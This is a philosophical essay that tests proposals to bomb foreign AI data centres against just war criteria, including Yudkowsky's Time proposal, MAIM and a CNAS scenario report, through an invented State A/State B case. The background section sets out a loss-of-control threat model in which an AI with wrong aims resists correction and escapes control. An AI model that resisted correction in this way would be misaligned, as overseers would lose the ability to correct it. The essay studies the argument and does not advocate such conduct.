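# Just war theory and preventive attack on dangerous AI projects

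## The criteria of a just war and the proposals to attack AI projects

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with when it is right to go to war and how people may fight in one. Just war theorists think that war is normally a grave wrong, that some wars are nevertheless right, and that people can work out which ones by argument, both before a war starts and afterwards. They disagree with pacifists, who hold that war is always wrong, and with realists in international relations, who hold that moral rules do not bind states and that a government should do whatever its interests call for.

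Just war theory draws on Augustine, who argued in the early fifth century that a Christian could fight to right a serious wrong. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas set three conditions: the ruler must have the authority to wage war, the people he attacks must deserve it through some fault, and he must intend to do good or avoid evil. Francisco de Vitoria used similar conditions in the 1530s to test the reasons Spaniards gave for conquering the Americas, and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius worked them into a system in 1625. The modern debate mostly goes back to Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) with the Vietnam War in mind. Walzer reasons chiefly from the rights of political communities. A later group, of whom Jeff McMahan is the best known, reasons from the rights of individuals, the same rights that make killing wrong in peacetime.

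Theorists split the subject in two. Jus ad bellum is the part that says when it is right to start a war or use military force. Jus in bello is the part about conduct, such as the ban on aiming at civilians. A state can pass one and fail the other, by fighting a justified war with atrocities or an unjustified one with great restraint. Whether to bomb a foreign data centre is first of all a question of jus ad bellum, and most modern writers give that part six criteria:

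- Just cause: someone has done or threatens a wrong that is grave enough to permit war in response.
- Legitimate authority: the body that decides for war has a right to make that decision.
- Right intention: those who go to war do it for the sake of the just cause, and do not use the cause as cover for something else.
- Last resort: no less harmful means has a reasonable chance of averting the danger.
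- Reasonable chance of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Proportionality: the harm that the war causes is not excessive compared with the harm it averts.

On the usual view, a war must meet all of these criteria. A country with an overwhelming cause but no prospect of winning still ought not to fight, because people would die for nothing. The criteria also depend on one another. Judging proportionality requires knowing which harms the just cause covers, and a low chance of success reduces the benefit that a government may weigh against the deaths. Every criterion depends on facts, although evidence is not itself on the list, and a government that attacks early has to guess at most of those facts.

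The full list of criteria is the safer starting point even for a single air raid. Walzer has suggested that force short of war deserves its own, somewhat more permissive rules, but a raid on a data centre would kill people in a country that has not agreed to it, and that country's government might well treat it as the beginning of a war.

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, but whether a war is legal under the Charter does not determine whether it is morally right.

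### What the proposals are afraid of

The proposals rely on three technical ideas. The first is the training run, the long computation on many specialised chips that produces a new AI model. During the run, a program repeatedly adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model does well at the tasks its developers give it. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, training uses clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and a single run will need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. After the run, the developers can move the finished model to other computers and operate it there on about half the power.

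People who want to stop an AI project think of bombing a building because ideas and software are easy to copy and hide, but a training run at the largest scale needs a huge site with a huge power supply. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are big, immobile and hard to conceal, and take a lot of money and labour to replace. There is also interest in acting early, because a strike before or during the run might prevent the model from existing, whereas a strike afterwards might destroy one copy of it.

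Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, including research, planning and persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Some of the proposals concern superintelligence and others AGI. The difference matters because an AI that equals a good human engineer is a much less obvious threat to everyone alive than one that far surpasses all engineers combined.

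The third idea is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer stop or correct it. Some people argue that this could end in human extinction. In their account, developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and they cannot reliably tell which aims it has learned. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would prevent it from achieving them. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, it would probably succeed. It could then use the world's resources in ways that leave humans unable to survive, even if it did not hate them. Many researchers doubt at least one step of this argument. For the moral question, it is enough for now that serious people believe it and that some of them have drawn conclusions about the use of force.

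### From a magazine article to a think tank's scenario exercise

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In March 2023 a group of researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

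So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of chips, cap the computing power allowed for training any model, lower that cap as training methods improve, and track every advanced chip sold. They would immediately sign agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. Finally, if intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, the signatories should fear a breach of the halt more than a shooting conflict, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs.

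Some readers took the last point as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional strikes and that he wants to keep the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the other country might retaliate with such weapons. He argued that the allies should strike even if the country has a nuclear arsenal and threatens to use it. He also wants them to announce this policy well in advance, because he thinks both world wars began partly through unclear warnings. He granted that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to bomb a non-signatory. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

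Announcing the policy in advance is sensible for any alliance that really would strike. Yudkowsky pointed out that this holds even if the alliance is wrong about the danger, because a country such as Russia had better know what its opponents will do. A clear warning lowers the chance that war breaks out through a misunderstanding, but it does not establish that the alliance is entitled to carry out its threat.

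The other question is how much the case for a strike depends on Yudkowsky's confidence that if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, everyone will die. Early critics replied that his plan makes sense only to somebody who is that sure, and that risking nuclear war would be insane if the odds were below one in five. They seem to dismiss the plan too quickly, because even a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies would be about the worst risk any government has ever faced. Whether a strike is justified depends on how much of that risk it would remove and how much harm it might cause, and the size of the danger alone does not determine either.

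A different argument appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors and using AI to strengthen their own country's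 economy and military.

The three say that they are describing a deterrent, not advocating attacks. Others have restated the argument as a prediction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for example, predicts that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone gets superintelligence, and will therefore use force to prevent it. Both versions are claims about what states do or will do, and neither implies that states would be right to do it.

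The moral question remains even if MAIM is meant only to deter. A threat deters only if the other side believes that someone will carry it out, which usually requires plans to do so. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. If deterrence fails, carrying out the threat is a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a danger that is not imminent and may never arise. Defenders of MAIM can argue that the threat will make an attack unnecessary, but they still need to say whether an attack would be justified if the threat fails.

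The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, followed in November 2025 with a draft international agreement against building superintelligence. One of its articles provides for the use of force.

The most recent proposal comes from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and has much less to do with extinction. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, considers how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. He goes through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, and both have it. His summary ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, including a scenario exercise in which officials would work out at what point, and how, Washington might step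 in to keep China from building AGI.

Such an exercise does not amount to a recommendation to attack. Stokes begins his discussion of a state that has fallen behind with sabotage, either by people who get into the site or by cyberattack, and he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last, calling them the option that would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an event on the report, he said American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify measures like these.

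Several press accounts went further. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reads as an instruction, although the sentence it quotes from Stokes about bombing ranks it as the most dangerous choice. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes him as calling for "readiness drills" up to and including strikes, which suggests troops rehearsing an attack, whereas Stokes asks officials to think one through. Both outlets also describe him as treating AGI as inevitable, but Stokes declines to judge whether or when it will arrive. He assumes a world in which it is close or already here so that he can ask what would follow.

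*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, likewise treats the report as advocacy and calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The charge is exaggerated but has some basis, because Stokes does include strikes among the options Washington should examine, even strikes before China has AGI, and a government that studies an option in detail finds it easier to choose. It is reasonable to ask for a moral examination of strikes alongside the military one.

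It is hard to know how far the idea has spread. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about preparing the United States for AGI, reports whispers about such strikes in war colleges and military journals and "even shouts from Silicon Valley". The speaker calls this rhetoric irresponsible and believes it is taking hold in capitals around the world, but names no government that has adopted it.

### Three dangers that call for separate treatment

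People who want to stop a foreign AI project may be afraid of very different things.

Those who propose an attack may fear a loss of control that kills everyone. Yudkowsky fears this, and his argument requires no other fear. The danger does not depend on who builds the system or what they want it for. It threatens the builders' own families as much as anyone else's, so Yudkowsky tells governments not to frame the matter as a conflict of national interests. On this view, the state that starts the training run is reckless but not necessarily hostile.

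States may instead fear that a rival will keep control of its AI and use it to dominate other countries, for example by disabling their weapons or dictating terms to them. MAIM addresses this fear most directly, since a state's bid for dominance is supposed to trigger the sabotage. This danger depends on human decisions, because even if the AI works, the rival's leaders have to choose to use it against others, and that use has to succeed. Stokes is cautious about whether it would succeed, arguing that building AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might find that unworkable or too expensive.

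Governments may instead fear only a loss of relative power. The rival grows richer, its army improves, its companies win markets, and the country that was first is now second, but nobody has been attacked or enslaved. Governments still mind this a great deal, and much of the writing about a "race" for AI is only about this loss.

An attacker might fear that an AI project may escape control, that a rival will use AI to subjugate others, or that he will lose his own lead. The target would be the same in each case, but the moral argument for attacking it would differ. The first fear requires technical evidence about the AI, and the second requires evidence about the plans and character of the rival's government. The third requires hardly any evidence, but the attacker must then explain why keeping a lead justifies killing. A writer who shifts between these fears can combine the severity of the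 first with the plausibility of the third, and so make an argument that none of the three supports.

Stokes's report is a useful example because it covers all three dangers. He lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between Washington and Beijing: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment (AI having the wrong aims) or loss of control, and the political effects of all these. Only the fourth concerns AI that escapes human control. He also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This shows that he is mainly worried about a rival's advantage, since it would be very strange to want the technology if he expected it to kill whoever builds it.

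The same check works on governments, and it makes the criterion of right intention more concrete. Suppose a state says it bombed a foreign project to save humanity from an uncontrollable AI, while its own companies continue similar training runs. Unless it has some special reason to trust its own runs, saving humanity was not its aim. Yudkowsky is consistent on this point, since his halt would begin in the United States and cover everyone. Governments will often have mixed motives, which do not by themselves make an act wrong. But if the fear of extinction is the whole justification for an attack, the attacker has to act like a state that really has that fear.

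States have already attacked data centres, though for none of these three reasons. The Intercept (2026) reported that in March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli war on Iran. In October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

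### State A and State B

Arguments about attacking AI projects easily become vague because each side assumes the facts that suit it. A hypothetical case with fixed numbers helps prevent this. State B belongs to no agreement that limits AI. In six months it will start a large training run in a data centre on its own territory. State A fears that the run will produce a superintelligence nobody can control, and its government is considering bombing the data centre with conventional weapons.

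| Fact of the case | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time until the training run starts | 6 months |
| Chance of human extinction, if the run is what A fears | 10% |
| People whom the strike would kill on site | about 200 |
| Chance that the strike stops the project | 50% |
| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | 2% |
| Chance that another project brings the same danger anyway, if the strike stops this one | 80% |

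These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true values. Yudkowsky would consider the 10% in the second row far too low, while many of his critics would consider it far too high. Using the same figures throughout keeps the assumed facts constant from one criterion to the next.

The 10% in the table applies only *if* the run is what A fears. B's engineers might be building something much weaker than A's intelligence service believes, or A's scientists might be wrong about what such a system would do. The case includes no figure for the chance that A is mistaken, because how sure A may be, and how sure it ought to be before it kills anyone, is a moral problem in its own right. Someone who reads the table as "a 10% chance that everyone dies unless A acts" has already assumed that A is right about the run, which is A's most disputable claim.

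The 50% is the chance of stopping the project, which is harder than hitting the building. Bombers may destroy the site, and B may still continue elsewhere with chips it kept off-site. The 80% in the last row applies only to the half of cases in which the strike stops B. It covers a later attempt by another country or company, and is included because other engineers will probably find the same method. The 2% risk comes from the strike itself, so A runs it whether or not the project ends.

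The deaths are the only item in the table that is practically certain. About 200 people will be at work in the building when the bombs hit, and A knows this when it orders the strike. Any good the strike might do is uncertain. The case leaves open who these people are and whether any of them has done something that would make it permissible to kill them. Some may have designed the training run, while others presumably maintain the cooling system or guard the gate.

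The case favors the attacker in one respect, because it involves the gravest of the three dangers, the death of everyone, and gives it a probability that no responsible government could ignore. If A feared only that B would use AI to dominate it, the table would need a probability of domination in place of the figure for extinction, and domination is a different and smaller harm. If A feared only losing its rank among the powers, it would be weighing 200 deaths and a risk of nuclear war against that loss of rank.

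In another respect, the facts count against an attack by A. B has not attacked anyone, nothing in the case indicates that it has a hostile plan, and the run that A fears has not begun. A has six months to negotiate, threaten, spy or sabotage, and B could change its mind in that time. The moral permission to strike first, including Walzer's looser test for it, originally comes from cases like that of someone who shoots an attacker with a raised weapon, who does not have that kind of time.

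## Deciding whether a strike would be preemptive or preventive

Most just war theorists allow a state to attack first when its enemy is about to strike. They call this a preemptive attack and regard it as slightly early self-defence. They are far more suspicious of preventive attack, where the danger is not imminent. The usual view is a presumption against preventive war, meaning that such an attack is wrong unless someone can make an exceptional case for it. A government that wants to bomb a data centre therefore has an incentive to call its plan preemptive, whether or not the danger is imminent.

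### From reflex to speculation

In the chapter "Anticipations" of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer arranges first strikes along a spectrum. At one end, a man hits out by reflex because he sees a fist coming at him. At the other, a government goes to war over something a neighbour might do in twenty years. Walzer tries to find the point in between where attacking first stops being a form of defence.

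One old test counts a strike as preemptive only if it is almost a reflex. In 1842 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, was arguing with Britain about its raid into New York State, which had destroyed a ship that supplied Canadian rebels. He said that such an attack required a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Walzer complains, as Swazo notes in *Just War Against Iraq in 2003?*, that this formula leaves it unclear whether the right to strike first has any substance. A government with time to hold a cabinet meeting has time to deliberate, so almost no real decision to go to war could meet the test.

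Wars to preserve a balance of power lie near the other end. European governments in the eighteenth century often argued that if one state was becoming strong enough to dominate the rest, the others could fight it early, while they still had a good chance of winning. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a neighbour's growing power justified war only if the neighbour had also shown signs of greed and ambition and had refused to guarantee its good behaviour. His main example was the War of the Spanish Succession, which England, Austria and the Dutch fought from 1701 to stop France and Spain from combining, and which killed hundreds of thousands of people. But he admitted that, with hindsight, the allies had been too suspicious.

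As Clough and Stiltner (2007) recount in *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword*, Hugo Grotius calls it "quite untenable" to take up arms merely to weaken a growing power that might one day be dangerous. If a neighbour bound by no agreement builds a fortress on his own soil that may some day cause harm, Grotius thinks the right response is to build a fortress of one's own. Before a state may attack, it must be morally certain that the neighbour has both the power and the intention to attack, and the danger must be immediate. Grotius adds that waiting gives time for other remedies and for lucky accidents.

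The fortress case is uncomfortably similar to that of State B's data centre. B is also building on its own territory, no agreement forbids the project, and the neighbours fear what it may eventually do. One obvious difference is that a fortress cannot kill everyone on Earth. Another is that Grotius's remedy may not work, since building a second uncontrollable AI would not protect A from the first.

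Walzer sides with Grotius about the balance of power, partly because he doubts that there is any practical way to decide when to fight for it by adding up harms and benefits. Unlike a border under attack, which is a physical fact, the balance exists, as he puts it, "in the mind's eye". *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003), an essay written during the debate about invading Iraq, similarly argues that a state that sets out to eliminate every threat it can foresee commits itself to an endless series of wars, because there will always be another threat.

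Walzer's other reason is that killing soldiers who are the instruments of somebody's aggressive intention is very different from killing soldiers who may or may not represent a distant danger, and who are doing only what they are entitled to do. He applied both reasons to Iraq in a 2002 article that The Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War* summarises. He argued that there was nothing to preempt, because nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday", and that the danger was distant and speculative, while the costs of a war would be near, certain and usually terrible. State A's figures likewise set a distant, speculative danger against near and certain costs.

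### Walzer's three conditions

Webster's rule seems too strict to Walzer and Vattel's too loose, so he draws a line of his own. A state may strike first when it faces what he calls a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

1. The other side shows a manifest intent to injure.
2. It is actively preparing, to a degree that makes this intent a positive danger.
3. The general situation is one in which waiting, or doing anything except fighting, greatly magnifies the risk.

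Each of Walzer's conditions is stricter than the corresponding one in Vattel. Walzer requires current and particular signs of hostility rather than past signs of ambition, actual preparation for war rather than growing power, and a danger that is getting worse now rather than a refusal to give guarantees about the future.

Walzer also argues that leaders do not threaten anyone merely by ranting and boasting, and that insults do not justify war. In his view, even small acts of violence may be a way of quarrelling within limits. Most importantly for AI, the ordinary preparations of an arms race are not a threat unless they break a limit that the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades are harder to classify, because whether they show hostile intent depends on the context.

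Walzer's test is less strict than readers often make it. He explicitly says that the line does not fall at the point of imminent attack, although Clough and Stiltner, for instance, report that he requires the attack to be imminent. He allows a state to strike an enemy who has not yet decided when to attack, or even whether to. On a strict definition of preemption, some of the strikes he approves are preventive. He would resist the label, because he thinks an enemy who meets all three conditions is already doing harm by threatening.

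### Israel's first strike in June 1967

Walzer applies the test to the Six Day War. In mid-May 1967, Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. United Nations observers quickly established that this was false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began to move troops into the Sinai. Four days later Egypt expelled the UN force that had separated it from Israel. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel had long said it would treat as a cause for war. On 29 May he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Jordan put its army under Egyptian command the next day, and Iraq joined the alliance a few days after that. Israel attacked on 5 June.

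Walzer calls Israel's first strike in 1967 a clear case of legitimate anticipation. He finds evidence of intent in Nasser's speeches and alliance, and of preparation in the troops in the Sinai. He stresses that the troop movements served no more limited goal, so they had no innocent explanation.

The third condition depends on how long each army could stay mobilized. Egypt had a large force of long-term regulars that it could leave on the border indefinitely. Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, who could not stay in uniform for long because they had civilian jobs. Each week of waiting therefore weakened Israel, and diplomacy was only making its isolation clearer. Yet Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war, since Nasser would probably have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army in place without fighting.

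So the case does not support the common version, in which Israel had good reason to think that a possibly fatal attack was about to come. *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* repeats that version with an "it is said". Walzer defends the strike without that claim. He argues that states may use force against threats of war whenever failing to do so would seriously risk their territory or independence. He compares such a state to a man in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will kill him and is hunting him down. The hunted man may surprise the hunter if he can.

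Historians have since disputed the facts. Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, had prepared an attack on Israel for late May, and Nasser called it off, so Egypt may have come closer to striking first than Walzer believed. But American intelligence analysts told President Johnson before the war that Israel would win quickly whoever struck first. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet that June, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. If the American analysts were right, the third condition is the weakest part of Walzer's case, because Israel could have survived a first strike. Walzer could still answer that no country should have to live for months with a hostile army on its border and its own reservists mobilised.

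Clough and Stiltner object to the third condition because they think it resembles the reasoning that Grotius rejected in his example of the fortress, where a state attacks to keep a risk from growing. This objection would be serious if the condition stood alone, because almost any government can persuade itself that its position will be worse next year. But Walzer considers the danger of waiting only when the other side has already shown that it means harm and is preparing to do it. Without those two conditions, his test would allow Vattel's wars after all.

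### Vergara: certainty instead of nearness

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara argues that preemption differs from prevention in how certain the wrong is. Vergara thinks the debate has been mistaken to focus on how soon the wrong would occur, because timing does not matter in itself.

Vergara relies on two invented cases. In one, a state learns that there is a 5% chance that its neighbour will attack in three days. In the other, it learns of a 95% chance of an attack in ten years. In both, the state can defend itself only by striking now. Vergara expects readers to feel that force is wrong in the first case and probably right in the second. Judging only by how soon the attack would come gives the reverse answers. He therefore defines preemption as force against a highly certain violation of rights and prevention as force against an uncertain one.

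To explain why nearly everybody else has looked at time, Vergara borrows from Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who described a "bias towards the near". People care less about pains and pleasures in the distant future than about close ones, although distance in time is by itself no reason to care less. Nearness is a decent rough guide to certainty, because the distant future is usually more uncertain, but Vergara thinks that theorists have mistaken nearness for certainty itself.

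Under his definition, preventive war is always unjustified. The other state has not yet violated anyone's rights, and starting a war over a wrong that is unlikely to happen is reckless toward other people, as drunk driving is. He compares it to using force against a man who is buying a knife, when most people who buy knives never stab anyone. If the man grabs the knife and shouts threats, there is much stronger evidence that he will attack, and so a much stronger case for stopping him.

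Vergara does not say how certain a threat must be to justify a strike. He points out that his opponents have not said how imminent it must be either, which seems fair. He is less fair in suggesting that existing theories would approve of war over a 5% chance. Grotius required the danger to be immediate and the intention to be morally certain, and Walzer required the intention to be manifest, so neither would approve of an attack on those odds. Vergara's first case refutes the view that only the timing of a threat matters, which few people hold.

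The more serious problem is that a test of certainty leaves out how bad the harm would be and what the other person is doing. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger's head and starts to pull the trigger. The stranger has a 10% chance of dying. Almost everyone would let the stranger shoot him first if there were no other escape, even though the stranger would probably survive. Vergara's best answer is probably that the man is already violating the stranger's rights, with complete certainty, by exposing him to the risk. But State A could then argue that a dangerous training run violates everyone's rights in the same way. The dispute would be about whether B's conduct wrongs other people, which can't be settled by estimating the probability of harm.

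Vergara's case of the distant attack has a problem too. Ten years is long enough for a government to fall, for its successor to decide against attacking, and for most of its present soldiers to leave the army, so people have the chance not to do wrong. A 95% forecast may already account for this, but the first strike would still kill people over a decision that nobody has yet made.

### Nabulsi: enough risk to count as self-defence

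Jamal Nabulsi's "Risky Business" (2020) builds on the work of Vattel, Walzer and David Luban, an American philosopher who has written about preventive war. According to the summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, Nabulsi argues that an anticipatory war can be legitimate self-defence when it aims to stop a threat that poses a "sufficient risk" to the attacking state. Risk here combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be.

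This easily accounts for the revolver case, since a one-in-ten chance of being killed is a large risk. It also explains why a 5% chance of a border skirmish and a 5% chance of a nuclear attack call for different responses. On this account, sufficient risk is only a necessary condition, so a state that faces it must still show that it meets the other criteria of a just war.

If a state multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood, a large enough harm can justify a strike even when it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing about eight billion people comes out as 8,000 expected deaths. A government could then call almost any advanced AI project a sufficient risk, and no evidence could completely reassure it. Nabulsi can avoid this by requiring enough likelihood as well as enough harm, so that a gigantic harm cannot make up for a negligible chance. The result then depends on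 where he sets the minimum likelihood, which people will disagree about especially when the harm is extinction. Some would find a one-in-a-thousand chance intolerable, and others would want something close to Grotius's moral certainty.

Clough and Stiltner would oppose loosening the test for striking first when the threat is larger. They conclude that the test should stay the same even for nuclear weapons, which can do damage that Grotius could not have imagined. Greater destructive power, they argue, gives states more reason to negotiate limits on weapons and maintain good relations with their neighbours. If it also gave them a wider right to attack, every state would become a target for whoever feared it most. This argument is persuasive for weapons, which do nothing until somebody decides to use them, but less so for a machine that might kill everyone without anybody deciding that it should,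 because good relations with its builders would be no protection.

### State A's strike under the three tests

The table below applies the three tests to the invented case. The first row shows the original case, and the other two change only what A fears.

| What A fears | Walzer's three conditions | Vergara's certainty | Nabulsi's sufficient risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Fails: nobody in B intends the harm | Fails: the chance is 10% at most | May pass, because the harm is so great |
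| Domination by B | Fails: B has shown no hostile plan | Fails: too many uncertain steps | Fails unless A has evidence of a hostile plan |
| Loss of rank | Fails: this is a war for the balance of power | Fails: the loss violates nobody's rights | Fails: the harm is too small |

The 10% in the first row is the maximum, because A has to multiply it by its confidence that it has identified the run correctly. If A is half sure, the chance of extinction from this run is 5%, the same chance Vergara gives for the attack in three days. Even if A is completely sure, the chance is 10%, the same as in Vergara's example of an unjustified preventive war, where a state invades because it sees a one-in-ten chance of being invaded.

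Being 99% sure that B's companies will overtake its own would not help A's case, because Vergara asks how certain a violation of rights is, and no country has a right to remain first.

Of the dangers, Walzer's test fits domination best, because domination involves an enemy who might choose to attack. The facts here don't meet the test. If B's leaders had settled on a plan to disarm A with the new system, and A had the documents, the first condition would be met and A could start to argue about the others. Vergara's test would still be hard to meet, because domination takes four steps: B must build a working system, keep control of it, decide to use it against A, and succeed. As an illustration, if each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all four is about 24%.

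#### Intent when the builder would die too

When the danger is loss of control, it is hard to find anyone with an intent to injure. B's leaders and engineers may be greedy, careless or badly informed, but they are not trying to cause their own deaths.

A might reply that people can be dangerous without malice. If a drunk man is about to drive a lorry into a crowd, a policeman may stop him by force even though the driver wishes nobody any harm. This example shows that force doesn't always require a hostile opponent, but it doesn't satisfy Walzer's first condition. Along his spectrum, Walzer searches for enemies, meaning states already engaged in doing harm, and he uses intent to distinguish them from states that might do harm later. If A drops the intent condition, it needs another way to say what B has done wrong. Recklessness is the natural candidate, but it is a further question whether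 recklessness can give A a just cause, and that cause would be different from the one Israel had in 1967.

The reply is also weaker if B's leaders sincerely believe that the run is safe. The drunk driver knows, or would know if he were sober, that lorries kill people, whereas experts disagree about the danger from AI. If A showed B strong evidence of the danger and B went ahead anyway, B's conduct would look much more like the driver's, but it would still not amount to an intent to injure.

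A also cannot appeal to the AI's intentions, because the system does not exist yet. And A's own fear rests on the claim that developers cannot reliably tell which aims a system has learned, so a foreign government could hardly say that those aims are manifest six months before training.

#### Whether a training run is active preparation

Walzer's second condition requires preparation that turns an intent to injure into a real danger. B is certainly preparing something, since it has a building, chips, a power supply and a starting date, but without the intent it is unclear what B is preparing for. Unlike Egypt's army in the Sinai, which had no peaceful use, a large AI model may have hundreds, from drug research to customer service, and B's engineers may be thinking only of those.

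If A fears domination, the training run is more like building an arms factory than moving troops to the border. The factory matters, but somebody must still decide to use the weapons it makes. Walzer would treat the run as ordinary arms racing, which does not count as a threat unless it breaks an agreed limit. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, because he would have the allies strike a country that never joined the halt. If a country signed and then secretly built a cluster, the breach would be some evidence of its intentions, but State B has not broken any agreement. One could argue that a halt observed by almost every other country had become a tacit limit, but the invented case includes no such halt.

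If A fears loss of control, the run may be much worse than preparation. Perhaps the system could escape during training, or so soon afterwards that nobody has time to react. Starting the run would then be the last human decision before the catastrophe, and A could not wait for an order to attack because none would be needed. This is the best argument for treating a training run as the equivalent of a drawn sword, the sign that Grotius took from the Roman historian Livy. But it supports a strike when the run is about to start, and A is considering one six months earlier, while the project is still preparing. The argument also doesn't raise the probability that the run would cause a catastrophe, which may be only one in ten.

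#### Calling the raid force short of war

A might argue that the presumption does not apply because it plans a single raid, not a war. Walzer's preface to the fourth edition of the book gives this some support. He writes that his arguments against preventive war do not apply to preventive force short of war, and his examples of such force include the no-fly zones over Iraq between 1991 and 2003, in which American aircraft bombed radar and anti-aircraft sites. So he does not think that bombing necessarily amounts to war.

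His reason, however, is that force short of war lacks the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war, which doesn't hold for a strike that carries a 2% chance of nuclear war. He also has in mind brutal regimes that have attacked or massacred people before and may well do so again, and nothing in the case suggests that B is one. A small raid on a remote, empty site in a country with such a record would be easier to defend on these grounds.

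### How governments misclassify an attack

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that academics who accuse politicians of blurring the two terms have difficulty drawing a clear line themselves, and that much of the distinction is a moral preference rather than an analytic one. The criticism has some merit, since Walzer's own test approves a strike on an enemy who was probably not about to attack. But the underlying facts are clearer than the labels. A government can determine separately whether B has threatened anyone, when the run starts and how likely a disaster is, before it decides whether to call a strike preemptive or preventive.

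Trouble often starts when people use "imminent" to describe how bad a threat is rather than how soon it will come. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 said that the concept of imminent threat had to adapt to enemies who use terror and easily hidden weapons. Clough and Stiltner document that some supporters of the Iraq war went further. The Catholic writer George Weigel held that for certain regimes the mere possession of weapons of mass destruction, or even the attempt to get them, was an imminent danger. The theologian Stephen Strehle wrote of Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons, that "just the mere possibility represents a clear and present danger".

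AI makes it easier to mistake a preventive strike for a preemptive one, because people often say that superintelligence or AGI is imminent, meaning that the technology will arrive soon. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that anyone is about to attack State A. State A's analysts could write "superintelligence is imminent" in one paragraph and "we face an imminent threat" in the next, and a minister might not notice that "imminent" now refers to an attack rather than to the technology.

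A government can also confuse how soon it must act with how soon its enemy will attack. Beres (2024) described war against Iran, before it had nuclear weapons, as "a time-urgent opportunity for anticipatory self-defense". He also argued that Iran had already begun the current round of aggression, which is a separate and more traditional ground for fighting. But the urgency in his phrase comes from the opportunity. In his argument, Israel should hurry because a war would be more dangerous later, whether or not Iran was planning to attack. The same confusion can arise over Israel's raid on Osirak, since a reactor is easiest to bomb before it starts operating.

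A closing window does not make a strike preemptive, though it may matter a great deal when A asks whether force is its last resort. Israel also had a deadline in 1967, because its reservists had to go home, but it faced an openly hostile army on its border. State A's deadline is the day B's training run begins. If A does nothing that day, a computation will start in another country, and by A's own estimate there is at most a 10% chance that this run will cause human extinction.

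## Deciding whether dangerous AI development is a just cause for war

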